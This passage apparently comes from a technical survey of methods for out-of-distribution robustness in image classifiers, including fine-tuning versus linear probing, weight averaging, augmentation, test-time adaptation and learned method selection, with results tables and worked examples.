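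For example, suppose the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has produced exactly the right feature, $h=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The network predicts $vh$, where $v$ is the new last layer and starts at 0. $x_2$ is 0 in all the fine-tuning data.

Linear probing changes only $v$ and reaches $v=1$, which is correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but $b_2$ stays at 1 because no training example depends on it. In very small steps, gradient descent keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ equal to 1, and it stops when $vb_1=1$. The solution is $b_1=1.27$ and $v=0.79$, so the network now predicts

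$$x_1+0.79\,x_2.$$

The fully fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly but gets the effect of $x_2$ wrong by 21%. Starting full fine-tuning from the linear probe's $v=1$ avoids this error, because the training loss is already zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with near-perfect pretrained features and test data that vary in directions absent from the fine-tuning data.

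The table gives average accuracy for real networks over ten shifts.

| Method | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and a similar re-creation of CIFAR-10, both of which were attempts to reproduce the original data. Full fine-tuning still did worse on average when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, with 61.3% against 67.1% for linear probing.

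Their evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Under the theory, fine-tuning should move the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. On one animal dataset it moved them more, but only by about 13%.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces good features for both distributions when its data covers inputs from both. Linear probing may therefore succeed on drawings because the pretraining data already included drawings, which is a form of domain contamination. Such a result shows that a model can keep an ability it already had.

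### Averaging parameters

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recover the lost accuracy after fine-tuning instead of preventing the damage. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of CLIP before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, with its parameters afterwards, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The table shows the result for a large CLIP model and $\alpha=0.5$.

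| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

This is surprising because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here, the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues also found that the two networks make different mistakes. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the original network was more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so each tended to determine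 the combined prediction where it was more accurate.

The method also reduces the need to choose hyperparameters well, which is hard without OOD data. Models trained with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets.

WiSE-FT works best when the original model already copes with the shift, but it can also help when the model copes poorly. On wildlife photos from new cameras, CLIP's initial accuracy was below 30%, and averaging still improved on the fine-tuned model by 6.2 points.

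SWAD (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), the one method that consistently beat ERM in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, averages the parameters from every step in part of a single training run. Averaging starts when the loss on validation data from the training domains stops falling and ends when that loss clearly rises. This raised accuracy on unseen domains from 85.5% to 88.1% on PACS, from 46.1% to 50.0% on Terra Incognita and from 40.9% to 46.5% on DomainNet. Over five datasets, the mean rose from 63.3% to 66.9%.

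Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to *flat minima*, regions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. With $I$ training domains $D_i$ and a test domain $T$, they bound the test loss by

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_D(\theta+\Delta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\text{a term that depends on sample size}.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the chosen parameters, which is small in a flat region. The bound assumes that one labelling rule holds in every domain. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so the middle term is close to 1, the largest possible loss. The bound therefore gives almost no information about the loss on PACS sketches, and the evidence for SWAD comes from its experimental results.

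### Augmentation and broader data

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies $t(x)$ of each picture and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,t}\left[\ell(f(t(x)),y)\right].$$

Data augmentation is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on a wider training distribution. It assumes that the altered examples keep their correct labels and that the alteration resembles the shift at test time, or at least removes the link between the label and a cue that will stop being predictive after the shift. Blurring a photograph of a cow leaves the pasture behind it, whereas pasting the cow onto random backgrounds means the background no longer predicts the label.

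Geirhos and colleagues' repainted version of ImageNet shows how hard such results are to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues report that adding the repainted pictures to ordinary ones raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 23.8% to 27.6% on ImageNet-R and from 39.8% to 45.7% on ImageNet-C, but lowered it from 76.0% to 74.6% on ImageNet itself. ImageNet-R includes paintings, and repainted photographs look a little like paintings, so adding them may have brought the training data closer to the test domain. The gain on ImageNet-C is better evidence of transfer, because repainting does not look much like noise or blur.

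Wortsman and colleagues note that methods designed for artificial shifts typically don't help with many natural ones. Cha and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix, which blend images or paste parts of one into another, were ineffective on unseen domains.

Broader training sets raise the same question on a larger scale, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed by varying the share of drawings and paintings in CLIP's training data. Collecting drawings is an excellent solution for a developer who needs to classify them, but the model's score on drawings then no longer measures performance on an unseen domain. Testing whether an augmentation teaches extrapolation requires a shift that is absent from both the original data and the altered pictures.

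### Adapting to unlabelled test inputs

*Test-time adaptation* keeps training the model after deployment, on inputs without labels. The best-known method, Tent, minimises the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k,$$

which is low when the model is confident. A prediction of 60% cow and 40% camel has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent adjusts only the scale and offset parameters in the network's normalisation layers. Because these parameters affect every input, confident predictions on some pictures can help with others from the same new camera.

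Tent has no labels to check predictions against, so it minimises entropy, which makes the model more confident in whichever class it already ranks highest. This assumes that the shift is mild enough for most of those predictions to be right, and that every input belongs to a known class. If horses are not among the known classes and the model classifies one as a cow, Tent increases its confidence in that error.

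Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured both effects. They made every batch half corrupted CIFAR-10 images and half equally corrupted images of house numbers. Tent has no protection against unknown classes, whereas SoTTA adapts only to confident predictions. OSTTA gives low-confidence inputs less weight, and SAR skips inputs that are uncertain or produce unstable updates. UniEnt minimises entropy on inputs it classifies as known and maximises it on the rest.

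| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 73.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 77.4% |
| Tent with separate class outputs | 85.1% | 83.0% | 74.7% |

SoTTA had the highest accuracy on known classes but the lowest AUROC, although it was designed for streams with unknown inputs. Tent, SoTTA and OSTTA all did worse than the unadapted model on OSCR, which combines labelling with rejection.

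Li and Shelhamer conclude that current open-set methods struggle to balance the two goals and filter out unknown inputs only imperfectly. UniEnt is no clear exception, although it improved on the unadapted model in every column, because the accuracy column counts every known input, with no option to reject. At the entropy threshold with the best balance, UniEnt rejected 90% of the house numbers, but the share of known pictures that it both accepted and labelled correctly fell to 65%. At its own best threshold, Tent rejected 60% of the house numbers and both accepted and correctly labelled 70% of the known pictures.

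The last row of the table is Li and Shelhamer's own baseline. It replaces softmax, whose probabilities must sum to 1, with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so a horse can score low on all of them. Whether this helps depends on which novelty score is used. When the score was maximum probability, the average of known and unknown accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.8%, but when it was entropy, the average fell from 65.0% to 61.4%.

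*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why unknown inputs do so much damage. One reason is that a method like UniEnt must separate known from unknown inputs before it adapts. Even with the best possible threshold, sorting by entropy was correct for only 76% of inputs on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 67% on corrupted ImageNet. The method therefore becomes more confident about some unknown inputs and less confident about some known ones.

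The other reason is geometric. If $a$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$, the logit is

$$\ell_k=\|w_k\|\,\|a\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Adaptation leaves $w_k$ fixed, so the easy way to lower entropy is to lengthen $a$. Doubling its length turns logits of (2, 0) into (4, 0) and raises the top probability from 88% to 98%, although the features match the class no better. Zhao and colleagues found that feature vectors grew for all inputs, which does little to separate known classes from unknown ones.

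Their method, ROSETTA, instead rewards a smaller angle between the features of a presumed known picture and the average features of its class, and shortens the features of presumed unknowns. They report better classification and rejection than earlier methods. ROSETTA still depends on the same kind of imperfect sorting. If it sorts a known picture as unknown, it shortens that picture's features, which makes the model less confident about a picture it should classify.

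### Adapting with very little target data

In a method published in January 2026, Kim and colleagues also use unlabelled pictures from the new domain, but before deployment. They draw ten random subsamples of the labelled data and fit a label predictor to each. They then train the final classifier against the worst weighted mixture of these predictors and against small shifts in the features of the unlabelled pictures. They assume that some mixture of the predictors is roughly right in the new domain.

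Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on house numbers and adapted it using ten unlabelled handwritten digits per class. It reached 91.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method and 59.6% for a model without adaptation. They describe a method for several sources, but in each of these experiments they used one source, which they split at random. They also tuned the method on ten labelled target examples per class. Without those labels, accuracy was 85.1%.

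On Waterbirds, with all waterbirds on land held out as the new domain, accuracy there rose from 48.4% to 87.3%. Every bird in this domain is a waterbird, so a classifier that called everything a waterbird would score 100%. The result therefore can't show how far the model learned to ignore the background. On Colored MNIST, accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%. All ten subsamples there contain the same misleading link between colour and label, so a mixture of predictors that rely on colour probably relies on colour too.

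### Predicting which method suits a shift

If each method suits a different shift, a developer needs a way to choose. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to choose among ERM, Group DRO, oversampling of rare groups, undersampling of common ones, and logit adjustment, which gives rare groups a wider margin. The network takes as input only a description of the dataset, including its size, class imbalance and the strength of its shortcut. To obtain training examples, they resampled CelebA into hundreds of small tasks and ran all five methods on each.

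The table gives the average worst-group error on new tasks, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and the selector was not trained on it.

| Choice of method | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always undersampling, the best single method | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Learned selector | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task, known afterwards | 44.9% | 36.4% |

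The selector beat every fixed choice, but it beat undersampling by only one or two points. It tends to choose undersampling when the shift is severe and data are plentiful, logit adjustment when the shift is large and data are scarce, and ERM or oversampling when the shift is mild.

Even choosing the best of the five methods for each task left a worst-group error of 45% on CelebA, so better selection can't make up for the methods' shortcomings. Jiang and Teney also limited the tests to tasks with two classes and one binary attribute, and they expect the selector to work only on shifts related to those it trained on. The selector would therefore also have to extrapolate to handle a new kind of shift.
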